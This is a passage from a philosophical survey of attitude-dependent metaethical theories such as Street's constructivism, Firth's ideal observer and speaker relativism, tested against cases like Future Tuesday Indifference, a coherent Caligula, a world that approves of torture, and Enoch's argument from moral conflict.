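Derek Parfit argued that a preference can be irrational even if it fits with everything else a person wants. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, unless they will happen on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. He knows the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one feeling it, but he doesn't care about it in advance.

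Parfit later gave a more general argument about agony, which doesn't depend on Tuesdays:

1. Everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony.
2. Someone could deliberate perfectly and still have no desire to avoid some future agony, which might not interfere with anything else he wants.
3. If all reasons depended on people's attitudes, he would have no reason to want to avoid it.
4. So some reasons don't depend on people's attitudes.

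Parfit aimed this at theories that base reasons on desires, but it also applies to Street's, because the man might not judge that he has any reason to avoid the agony.

A defender of attitude-dependent reasons could reply that the man will want the agony to stop once it starts, and that this future desire gives him a reason now. The reply is plausible, since agony that nobody minds hardly seems to be agony. But Street's theory ties a person's reasons to the values he has at the time. If later values counted in general, a man who knew he was going to become a racist would have a reason to help the Ku Klux Klan today. Anyone who counts future attitudes to pain but not future racist values has to explain the difference.

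Hopster considers the reverse case, a former Klansman who now despises his old attitudes. On Street's view, his younger self was mistaken only if something he valued at the time counted against his racism. Hopster suggests that if nothing did, the older man may be confused when he criticises his younger self. But he doesn't sound confused, since people often think they used to be wrong in ways they couldn't have recognised at the time.

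Street defends the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays by asking what he would be like. Perhaps he starts to care about his pain at midnight, when Tuesday begins. Then on Monday he makes plans that he will try to undo on Tuesday, almost as if two people were fighting over one body. It may seem wrong for the Monday self to treat the Tuesday self this way, but it could be wrong without being irrational. Or perhaps he remains indifferent all through Tuesday, and feels pain as calmly as a Buddhist monk might feel hot coals. In that case, he would be sensible to schedule his pain for a day when it won't distress him.

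Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, thinks that this calm man, whom Street calls Indy, isn't the kind of person Parfit's example is about. Indy cares about distress, but pain happens not to distress him on Tuesdays. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain.

Chappell therefore gives Indy a choice. He can suffer intensely on Tuesday, after we convince him that it is Wednesday so that his usual detachment doesn't help him, or he can suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

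Chappell is right that Street makes the preference look sensible by changing what the man feels. This doesn't refute Street's theory, because she can still say that someone who chose the intense suffering would be making no mistake. But she would have to say this about a man who suffers on Tuesdays exactly as we would.

### People who contradict themselves

Levy's own objection concerns people who are much less coherent than Caligula. Suppose you are at a café and judge that you ought to have the soup and not the salad, but also that you ought to have the salad and not the soup. You hold both judgements at the same time and equally firmly, knowing that they conflict.

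By Street's rules, if you contradict yourself like this, you haven't made a genuine judgement either way. If you have made no other judgements about the soup or the salad, you seem to have no reason to order either. Levy finds this implausible, because both are tasty and filling, which surely gives you some reason to order each.

Street could point out that you also think you should have lunch, so you have a reason to do whatever is necessary for that. But neither dish is necessary, since the other would do. She could add that people have reason to do anything that would be *enough* to achieve their aims. But killing yourself would be enough to end your hunger, and you may judge that you have no reason to do that. Levy argues that if Street lets this judgement cancel the reason, she should treat necessary steps the same way. A traveller who must get to Rome would then lose his reason to go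 there if he saw no reason to board a plane and didn't realise that flying was the only way to get there.

This may not matter much when you are choosing lunch, since you still have a reason to eat one dish or the other, and a friend could tell you to pick either. But Street's rules also apply to a slaveholder who judges, with equal conviction and full awareness, that he must free the people he owns and that he must not. If he had judged only that he must free them, and nothing else he valued counted against it, he would have had a reason to do so. He seems to lose that reason by contradicting himself, and it would be absurd to tell him that either choice is fine.

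### Looking for something everyone shares

Street has argued that one conclusion, constructivism itself, follows from every standpoint. If it were true only for people whose values supported it, realists could reply that their own values don't. She thinks her evolutionary argument against realism gives everyone a reason to accept constructivism, whatever they value.

Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that Street's argument for constructivism conflicts with her view that reasons for *belief* also depend on people's standpoints. The argument assumes, for example, that we should prefer scientific hypotheses that are simpler and explain more. Guardo imagines someone called Shannon who doesn't share such standards, and who might think it wrong to draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. Street's argument may give Shannon no reason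 to become a constructivist. Guardo doesn't consider this a serious problem, because actual realists accept the usual scientific standards. In any case, Caligula's victims would be no better off if he had to be a constructivist, since he could accept the theory and go on torturing them.

In the 2016 paper *Constructivism in Ethics and the Problem of Attachment and Loss*, Street looks for a shared starting point that would have moral consequences. She wants to find a practical problem that everyone who values anything faces, and then argue that the best solution is an ethical one. The problem she proposes is that we can lose whatever we are attached to. One of her examples is Kisa Gotami, a mother in a Buddhist story who goes nearly mad with grief when her child dies and receives help from the Buddha. Street hopes that meditative traditions such as Buddhism can show us how to live with the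 prospect of loss in a way that would also make us more compassionate.

This idea is attractive, and most people do face the problem. But they find other ways to deal with it, such as keeping busy or caring less, and a slaveholder who fears losing his estate may hire more guards. Compassion is an especially poor solution for Caligula. It might end his fear of losing his victims, but only by destroying the aim that made him want them, which would be another loss by his own standards.

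Dale Dorsey's solution is to let humanity's shared evaluative nature, rather than each individual's own attitudes, determine people's reasons. He calls this view perfectionist Humean constructivism and draws on Hume's ideas about beauty and taste. If human nature is opposed to cruelty, a human Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people even though nothing he personally values supports it.

This allows Dorsey to say that Caligula is mistaken, but it gives up much of the appeal of Street's theory, which based people's reasons on what they themselves cared about. Caligula can ask why he should follow the nature of a species he happens to belong to, just as he could ask why he should obey Firth's ideal observer. It is also unclear what our shared nature favours. People everywhere seem capable of compassion, but they also tend to favour their own group, and many societies have practised slavery.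 If Dorsey counts the compassion and discounts the favouritism, he has to justify that choice without assuming that compassion is better.

Lenman (2012), in *Expressivism and Constructivism*, thinks Street's view is unstable because she doesn't explain what kind of mental state a judgement about reasons is. If it is a belief, she should say what people believe. If it is more like a desire, he thinks she should become an expressivist. He takes the latter view himself and gives other people a larger part in his account of moral reasons. He suggests that to call something a moral reason is to want it to guide our deliberation because we might all agree to endorse it, insofar as we are reasonable.

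On this account, moral inquiry is a shared attempt to find rules we can live with. Lenman's conviction that torture is wrong amounts to a deep unwillingness to accept any rules for his society that permit it. Anyone who wants to live in a moral community with him has to deal with that unwillingness or persuade him to give it up.

Caligula may prefer to get his way by force. Lenman thinks there are extremely good moral reasons against doing that, which he endorses as a participant in morality and doesn't try to derive from Caligula's values. He can therefore condemn Caligula without reservation, but only because he doesn't think that attitudes make torture wrong. He says it would be disastrous to think that torture would stop being wrong if he changed his mind. So his view is more an alternative to attitude-dependent accounts than a repair of one. He also leaves open who "we" are, which a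 slaveholder and an enslaved woman would disagree about.

Hopster would settle for moral truths that follow from nearly every human standpoint. He expects these standpoints to overlap a great deal, because people share most of their evolutionary history and many practices. Probably everyone agrees that a fire is a reason not to put your hand in it, although there could be creatures who disagree. He accepts that some moral conflicts between fully coherent people may be tragic, because nothing ultimately settles who is right.

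He has a point, since a law against murder is still useful even if one person in ten million has no reason to obey it except fear of punishment. But agreement about fire is weak evidence that people would agree about how to treat strangers, because people who burn themselves suffer for it, while people who enslave strangers often profit. The few people to whom a moral truth didn't apply would also include some of those we most want to criticise.

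### Telling Caligula to stop

Hopster points out that even if Caligula has reason to torture people, the rest of us may have reason to prevent him. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith asks whether that is all we want to say. He imagines bored men beating a homeless man in an alley for fun. If he came across them, he would want to say "Stop", and mean more than that he disliked what they were doing or was ready to fight them.

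We could say several things about Caligula, and Street's theory treats them differently:

| Claim | What it depends on | Is it true if Caligula is perfectly coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| **What he does is wrong by our standards, and we should stop him** | Our values | Yes, if our values support it |
| **He deserves blame** | Whether blaming someone implies that he had a reason to act differently | Disputed |
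| **He has a reason to stop** | His values | No |

Like Williams, we can call a man cruel without claiming that he has any reason to change. People who are angry with Caligula may not notice that these are separate claims. Someone who thinks that blaming a person means telling him he should have seen a reason to act differently can't blame Caligula if she also thinks he had no such reason, though she can still hate what he does and lock him up.

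Showing that every actual torturer is mistaken by his own standards might not vindicate Street's theory. Carlsmith remembers a subjectivist who thought the Nazis were mistaken in this way, because they really wanted physical and emotional security and were pursuing it in a very confused way. He doubts that our condemnation of the Nazis depends on whether she was right.

Even if the men in the alley are mistaken about what they want, showing this would justify only advising them to stop. It wouldn't explain why we may order them to. Carlsmith takes this distinction between command and counsel from Stephen Darwall, who discusses it in connection with Thomas Hobbes. If a man is standing on your foot, you can inform him that, by his own standards, the world would be better if he moved, or you can tell him to get off. Most people think you have the authority to tell him. But if Bob is making a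 terrible mistake by refusing chemotherapy, his mistake doesn't give you the authority to order him to have it.

Carlsmith thinks that realists have a similar problem. Suppose it were an independent fact that everyone ought to maximise pleasure. If we told the men in the alley that they were failing to do this, we would still only be giving them information. A realist can say that the men have a reason to stop no matter what they care about, which Street can't always say. But the realist would still have to explain what gives anyone the standing to demand that they stop.

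Carlsmith tentatively answers that some norms may be worth committing to for a very wide range of agents, because they let agents with different aims pursue them without destroying one another. He thinks this might be true even of people who value pleasure and an AI that values only paperclips. On this view, when we tell the men to stop, we speak for those norms as well as for ourselves and the homeless man, and we treat the attackers as members of a community that could share them. Carlsmith admits that this doesn't fully capture his reaction to the beating, which feels more like God roaring in anger.

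Like Gauthier's theory, Carlsmith's answer may give the most powerful people no reason to accept the rules. The men in the alley depend on others not to hurt them, so they probably have reason to support a rule against beating people. But a slaveholder may need only other free people to follow such rules, and a coherent Caligula with a loyal army might prefer fighting everyone to giving up torture. If nothing Caligula values gives him a reason to accept the rules, we can still order him to stop, but on Street's theory it is hard to see how the order could be more than a threat.

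## Testing accounts against changed attitudes and moral disagreement

It is harder to say what would follow if everyone shared Caligula's unusual values than if only he held them. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, imagines worlds where a mutation or a change in the atmosphere has led people to approve of torture for fun. If approval makes acts permissible, torture seems permissible in those worlds, which Vallentyne thinks is crazy. Critics also object that attitude-dependent accounts eliminate moral disagreement, because two people who each report their own standards don't contradict each other.

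### A world that approves of torture

Suppose an act is wrong if and only if, and because, people would disapprove of it after thinking it over with full information. People in our world would disapprove of torture for fun. Imagine a "cruel world" where people know exactly how much such torture hurts and approve of it anyway. On this account, torture for fun is wrong in our world but permissible in the cruel world.

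Correcting factual mistakes doesn't help, since the cruel people aren't making any. Vallentyne thinks ideal observer theories avoid the problem, but he means perfectly benevolent observers. Firth's observer is only "otherwise normal". If that means normal for the world where the act takes place, an ideal observer in the cruel world might approve of torture too.

A common repair is to add the word "actually". Koons (2003) writes in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* that David Wiggins ties what is good to the responses we *actually* tend to have, and that Lewis considered doing the same in his theory that values are what we would value in ideal conditions. On the repaired account, an act in any possible world is wrong if and only if we, as we actually are, would disapprove of it.

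Vallentyne compares this to a well-known view about the word "water", on which water is whatever has the chemical structure of the liquid that actually flows in our rivers. If some other clear liquid had flowed in them, it wouldn't have been water. Similarly, we can use our own disapproval to fix the standard for wrongness and then apply that standard to the cruel world, whatever its inhabitants think. This lets us say that torture would be wrong even if everyone approved of it, so the account passes the stability test.

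The trouble is that people in the cruel world can add "actually" too, and when they use the word, it refers to their world.

| Account | Speaker | Torture in our world | Torture in the cruel world |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without "actually"** | Anyone | Wrong | Permissible |
| **With "actually"** | One of us | Wrong | Wrong |
| **With "actually"** | One of them | Permissible | Permissible |

Suppose we tie moral facts to our actual attitudes. People who approve of torture for fun can tie them to theirs, and say, as truly as we say the opposite, that it would be permissible even if everyone disapproved of it. Michael Smith noticed this problem in the 1989 symposium with David Lewis. He imagines disliking people who don't care about justice, including himself in possible worlds where he cares only about himself. But in one of those worlds, he dislikes his actual self for caring about anything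 else. Smith thinks each dislike looks peculiar next to the other, and that pointing to his actual dislike does not make it less arbitrary. Lewis also doubted the appeal to actual attitudes, which he thought did more to "hinder the expression of our worry" than to remove it.

Revising cultural relativism so that the speaker's society sets the moral standard doesn't solve its problem with moral progress. After abolition, members of the society can truly say that slavery was wrong in 1750, but members in 1750 could truly say that slavery would still be permissible in a later century that condemned it. The revision doesn't help the reformer either, because her own society still sets the standard.

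The repair also assumes that "we" share one set of attitudes. Koons doubts this, because how someone would respond in ideal conditions depends partly on the moral beliefs she already holds. A person committed to animal rights would probably still condemn killing animals painlessly for food, however much she learned, while someone else might not. Koons calls the idea that we have responses untouched by our moral upbringing "the myth of the innocent disposition". To decide whose upbringing should count, we would already need the moral truths that the responses are meant to provide.

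### Whether the repaired account is realism in disguise

Vallentyne thinks that an account with a fixed standard isn't really attitude-dependent at all. He argues roughly as follows:

1. Once we fix whose reactions count, and in which world and conditions, those reactions no longer vary.
2. The judges aren't reacting at random. They disapprove of acts for having certain features, such as causing pain for fun.
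3. So in every possible world, an act is wrong if and only if it has one of those features.
4. If two attributes go together in every possible world, they are the same attribute.
5. So to be wrong is just to have one of those features, and our attitudes only help us pick them out.

The fourth premise is the doubtful one. Vallentyne admits that there are stricter ways of telling attributes apart, but thinks his is the relevant one. His test doesn't seem fine enough for this dispute, which is about what *makes* torture wrong, because two things can go together in every possible world even though only one explains the other.

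A defender of the repaired account can therefore say that torture is wrong because it causes pain for fun, and that causing pain for fun makes acts wrong because of our attitudes. But she still has to explain why our attitudes determine what is wrong and those of people in the cruel world don't. She can't appeal to the word "actually", since people in the cruel world can also use it to refer to their own attitudes. If she answers that our attitudes respond to what really matters, she has accepted moral realism.

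### "Wrong even if we all approved" as a moral claim

Expressivists can also make sense of the thought that torture would be wrong even if we all approved of it. Simon Blackburn treats it as a moral claim, writing that "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing". On his view, someone who says that torture would still be wrong if we approved of it is expressing disapproval of torture in that situation too. Someone who thought torture was wrong only because we disapproved of it would be paying attention to our reactions and ignoring the victims. That is an ugly moral view, and an expressivist can reject it as firmly as any realist.

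Sinclair (2008), in *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, explains the claim that wrongness doesn't depend on what we think in terms of attitudes towards other attitudes. We tend to approve of people whose moral attitudes come from sympathy and disapprove of those whose attitudes come from fear or prejudice. When we say that wrongness doesn't depend on what we think, we express approval of people whose moral attitudes respond to things like pain rather than to their own opinions.

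Nick Zangwill objects that people can reject a moral view and still understand morality, but someone who thinks acts become wrong whenever he calls them wrong doesn't seem to understand the word "wrong". Sinclair answers with the example of Freddy, who calls things he disapproves of "blad" and thinks he always uses the word correctly. If someone asks Freddy why kicking dogs is blad, he can say that he thinks it is, or that he disapproves of it, but neither answer gives anyone else a reason to agree. Such a word couldn't help people coordinate their attitudes, which expressivists think is the purpose of moral words. So an expressivist can agree with Zangwill that Freddy's word isn't a moral one.

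In *Quasi-Dependence*, Berker finds a gap in Blackburn's account. Blackburn treats "kicking dogs is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "if we didn't disapprove of kicking dogs, it wouldn't be wrong". But one thing can vary with another without depending on it, as in the case of the diamond and the appraiser who never errs. So expressivists who have explained the "if" claim haven't yet explained the "because" claim. Berker thinks they could start from the "because" in "she dislikes him because he's a liar", which gives someone's basis for an attitude, although he sees a problem with this proposal.

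Firth isn't an expressivist, so he can't simply borrow Blackburn's answer. He still has to say what the moral facts would be in the cruel world. If Blackburn is right that claims about what morality depends on are themselves moral claims, then "slavery is wrong because an ideal observer would disapprove of it" is a moral claim. We can then ask whether we should object to slavery for that reason or because of what it does to people.

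Salinger (2023), in *Expressivism and moral independence*, argues that whether morality depends on us is ultimately a first-order moral question, like whether lying is wrong. Salinger doesn't claim that every theory about the nature of moral judgement is itself a moral theory, but such theories might still have moral consequences. For example, "Arsenic is poisonous" isn't a moral claim, but it has moral consequences because it is wrong to put poison in people's food.

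Jeremy Fantl argues that we may use violence to prevent harm only if the harm is *objectively* wrong. Most people think such violence is sometimes justified, and if they are right, some harms must be objectively wrong. Ronald Dworkin similarly thought that governments and citizens can't justify coercing people unless they suppose their principles are objectively true. Salinger takes no position on whether Fantl's argument succeeds, but points out that it is a moral argument, so we have to assess it by asking what justifies using force. Fantl's premise then looks doubtful. If an overseer is whipping a woman, the obvious justification for grabbing his arm is what he is doing to her, and it is hard to see why that justification would be weaker if Firth's theory were true.

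Julian (2017), in *Objectivity and Intersubjectivity in Moral Philosophy*, criticises people who treat claims about objectivity as nothing more than abstract moral claims. This lets them label anyone who doubts that morality is objective a moral sceptic, and then reject moral scepticism as morally implausible. Julian accepts that there are moral facts, but thinks we create them together by holding one another accountable.

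He seems right that moral argument can't settle the whole question. When Street asks how evolution could have led us to independent moral truths, she isn't asking how anyone should behave, and finding her conclusion repugnant wouldn't refute it. Salinger's point is more convincing when applied to arguments like Fantl's, which start from premises about what people may do to one another.

### Two true reports

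Suppose an abolitionist says that slavery is wrong and a slaveholder says that it isn't. If each is reporting a personal standard, they may both be telling the truth, like two people who say "it's raining" and "it's dry" about different towns. But most of us think the abolitionist and the slaveholder contradict each other. Smith counts it as a platitude that if one person says an act is right and another says it isn't, at most one of them is correct.

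Adding "actually" makes this problem worse. If each world's attitudes fix what its inhabitants mean by "wrong", people in the cruel world who say that torture isn't wrong aren't denying anything we say. Koons imagines aliens with attitudes so different from ours that we might describe them as practising "schmorality". We might then only be able to talk past them.

This objection applies to accounts on which the standard varies with the speaker, but not to Firth's theory, which has the same standard for every speaker. Defenders of speaker-relative accounts have three main replies.

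One reply is that attitudes can conflict even when reports of them don't. If you want the window open and I want it shut, our wishes conflict, though we may each describe them accurately. In *An Ethical Dialogue*, Blackburn considers two people who disagree about whether we ought to give a tenth of our income to charity. Someone with a settled view will think the other person is wrong. Blackburn thinks a relativist who says that each has their own truth is just avoiding a decision about how much to give.

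That is a good answer for an expressivist, who thinks the two people are taking sides. It is less helpful to a subjectivist, who thinks they are *reporting* which side they are on. If I say I want the window open, you won't reply "That's false", but the slaveholder does say this to the abolitionist. A subjectivist could add that moral claims express attitudes as well as reporting them. But then the expression explains the disagreement, and the report adds nothing to the explanation.

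Another reply makes truth relative to the person assessing a claim. On the assessment-sensitive relativism that Gonzalez-Cabrera discusses, the slaveholder rejects the same claim that the abolitionist accepts, so it makes sense for the slaveholder to call it false. This relativism may also help theories like Lewis's. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, addresses the problem that if values are what "we" are disposed to respond to in a certain way, and we don't all respond alike, there may be no values. If truth is relative to the assessor, people who respond differently can each have beliefs about value that are true by their own assessment.

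This explains the contradiction better, but the abolitionist has to accept that slavery is permissible as assessed from the slaveholder's position. She can still call his view false, because she always assesses it from her own position. But he can say the same of hers, just as people in the cruel world can use "actually" as we do. Whether ordinary speakers understand moral claims this way is partly an empirical question, and Gonzalez-Cabrera suggests studying how people judge disagreements across different contexts.

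Relativists can also say that people who argue about morality usually share a standard. Björnsson and Francén Olinder, in *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, describe a relativist who takes moral claims to be about basic standards for cooperation, either ones the speaker endorses or ones that are salient in moral discussion. If two people who disagree have the same standard in mind, at most one of them can be right about what it requires. Harman's implicit agreements could supply such a standard. A shared standard would also explain why people bother to argue, since one of them may have misunderstood a rule they both accept.

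This is the most natural account of arguments between people with similar values. But on this account, an abolitionist and a slaveholder whose basic standards differ have no common question that either could be right about. And if they don't know whether they share a standard, they can't tell whether they disagree or are talking past each other.

### Enoch's argument from conflict

In his 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*, Enoch argues against attitude-dependent accounts by considering how people should behave when they disagree. Suppose you and I want to spend the afternoon together, but you would rather play tennis and I would rather see a film. We should toss a coin or take turns, and it would be wrong for either of us to insist. Now suppose we are defusing a bomb. You rightly think we should cut the red wire, and I think we should cut the blue one. Cutting the blue wire would kill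 us, so you shouldn't agree to toss a coin.

Enoch thinks moral conflicts are more like the one about the bomb. In an example that Björnsson and Francén Olinder use to explain his argument, two researchers have to choose a method for an experiment on animals. One method avoids suffering, while the other is slightly cheaper and causes a lot of it. A researcher who objects to the suffering may hold out for the first method, even if her colleague thinks that animal suffering doesn't matter morally. *Robust realism* (2026), a teaching handout, sets out the argument in steps, which go roughly like this:

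1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that moral judgements only report preferences, such as a preference for tennis over films.
2. Then moral conflicts are just conflicts of preference.
3. People whose preferences conflict should find an impartial solution, and shouldn't insist on getting their own way.
4. So people in moral conflicts shouldn't insist either.
5. But in moral conflicts it is often permissible to stand firm.
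6. So moral judgements don't only report preferences.

Enoch concedes that nobody holds the view in the first step, which he calls Caricaturized Subjectivism. But he thinks the argument also counts against more sophisticated views that base morality on our responses. Defenders of these views could say that moral attitudes are a special kind of preference, on which people needn't compromise. Enoch replies that this is ad hoc unless they can explain why moral attitudes are special.

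Like Fantl's argument, this one has moral premises. According to the handout, a determined antirealist could reject the fifth step. She would then have to tell the researcher to toss a coin over the animals and tell an abolitionist to compromise with a slaveholder. Few people would accept this. The third step is easier to question.

### Whether the stakes explain the difference

Enoch admits many exceptions to the rule that people should compromise when their preferences conflict. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, think these exceptions seriously weaken his argument. If you have two watches and I have none, you don't owe me one just because I want both. If you want to eat Brussels sprouts and I want you to eat dog food, you needn't eat a mixture of the two. The couple choosing between tennis and a film are unusual because they most want to be together. Perhaps they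 should compromise because they need to cooperate, and not just because their preferences conflict.

In reply, Enoch suggests that there is always some pressure to compromise, but that stronger considerations often hide it. Manne and Sobel see no evidence of this. If I want more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us is under any pressure to become indifferent.

Moral conflicts can also call for a compromise. Suppose two people can save a child only by acting together, and each thinks a different way of doing it would be slightly better morally. They have argued and still disagree. Surely they should toss a coin, even though each still thinks their own way is morally better.

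Manne and Sobel suggest that whether you may stand firm in a conflict depends on the stakes. On their principle, you generally may if it is particularly important that you get your way, whether the conflict is about morality or preferences. They test this against Enoch's explanation by comparing conflicts with similar stakes.

| What is at stake | Conflict of preferences | Conflict of moral views | Manne and Sobel's verdict |
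|---|---|---|---|
| **How to spend an afternoon** | One wants to see a film, the other to play tennis | One thinks they should volunteer for a film society, the other that they should help teach tennis to troubled teenagers | Compromise in both cases |
| **Serious pain for a dog** | One wants to torture a dog and agrees that it is wrong, the other would rather play tennis | One thinks it is fine to hurt dogs, the other thinks it is wrong | The one who opposes the cruelty may stand firm in both cases |
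| **What Jill eats** | Jack wants shrimp in their shared meals, but Jill finds shrimp disgusting | Jack wants shrimp in their shared meals, but Jill thinks eating shrimp is wrong | Jill may stand firm in both cases |

The shrimp example is especially useful because Jack's preference is as strong as Jill's. Jill may still refuse because being able to veto what one eats matters more than being able to eat whatever one likes.

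Enoch's best counterexample is about two grieving doctors, the only ones in town, who would each rather not work. A great deal is at stake, but neither may simply refuse. Manne and Sobel answer that the patients' need for a doctor matters most. If the two were hospital clowns, it might be fine for both to stay at home. Manne and Sobel could also answer more simply that if time off matters equally to both doctors, it isn't more important for one of them to get her way than for the other.

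Their principle seems to fit these examples better than Enoch's does, but it relies on some things being more important than others. Manne and Sobel allow importance to be either personal or impersonal, and accept that a crude subjectivist may have only the personal kind. That would be a serious problem for the subjectivist, because the man who wants to torture a dog may care more about doing so than his companion cares about stopping him, and a slaveholder may care enormously about his estate. To say that the dog's pain or an enslaved woman's freedom matters more, we need a standard beyond how much the people in conflict care.

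More sophisticated accounts can give a principled reason for treating moral attitudes differently from other preferences. Björnsson and Francén Olinder suggest that judging an act right already involves judging that it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. A researcher who wants to spare the animals in an experiment thinks she has already given enough weight to her colleague's wish to save money, so she has no reason to count it again by tossing a coin. Expressivists and speaker-relativists can both say this. If moral attitudes exist partly to guide us when our preferences conflict, we can't simply weigh them alongside those preferences, so treating them as special is not ad hoc.

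The slaveholder may also believe that he has taken proper account of everyone and is therefore entitled to stand firm. A realist can say that he is simply mistaken, but a speaker-relativist can say this only by her own standard, which brings back the problem of the two true reports.

Firth avoids this problem because his theory treats moral conflicts as disagreements about facts. The abolitionist and the slaveholder disagree about how an ideal observer would react to slavery. If the abolitionist is right and has better grounds for her view, she can refuse to compromise for the same reason you can refuse to toss a coin over the bomb. But ideal observers might be divided about some cases, such as whether to lie to a dying father. If one daughter wants to lie and the other wants to tell him the truth, there may be no fact that entitles either of them to insist. Firth might then have to tell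 them to compromise, though that may be good advice.
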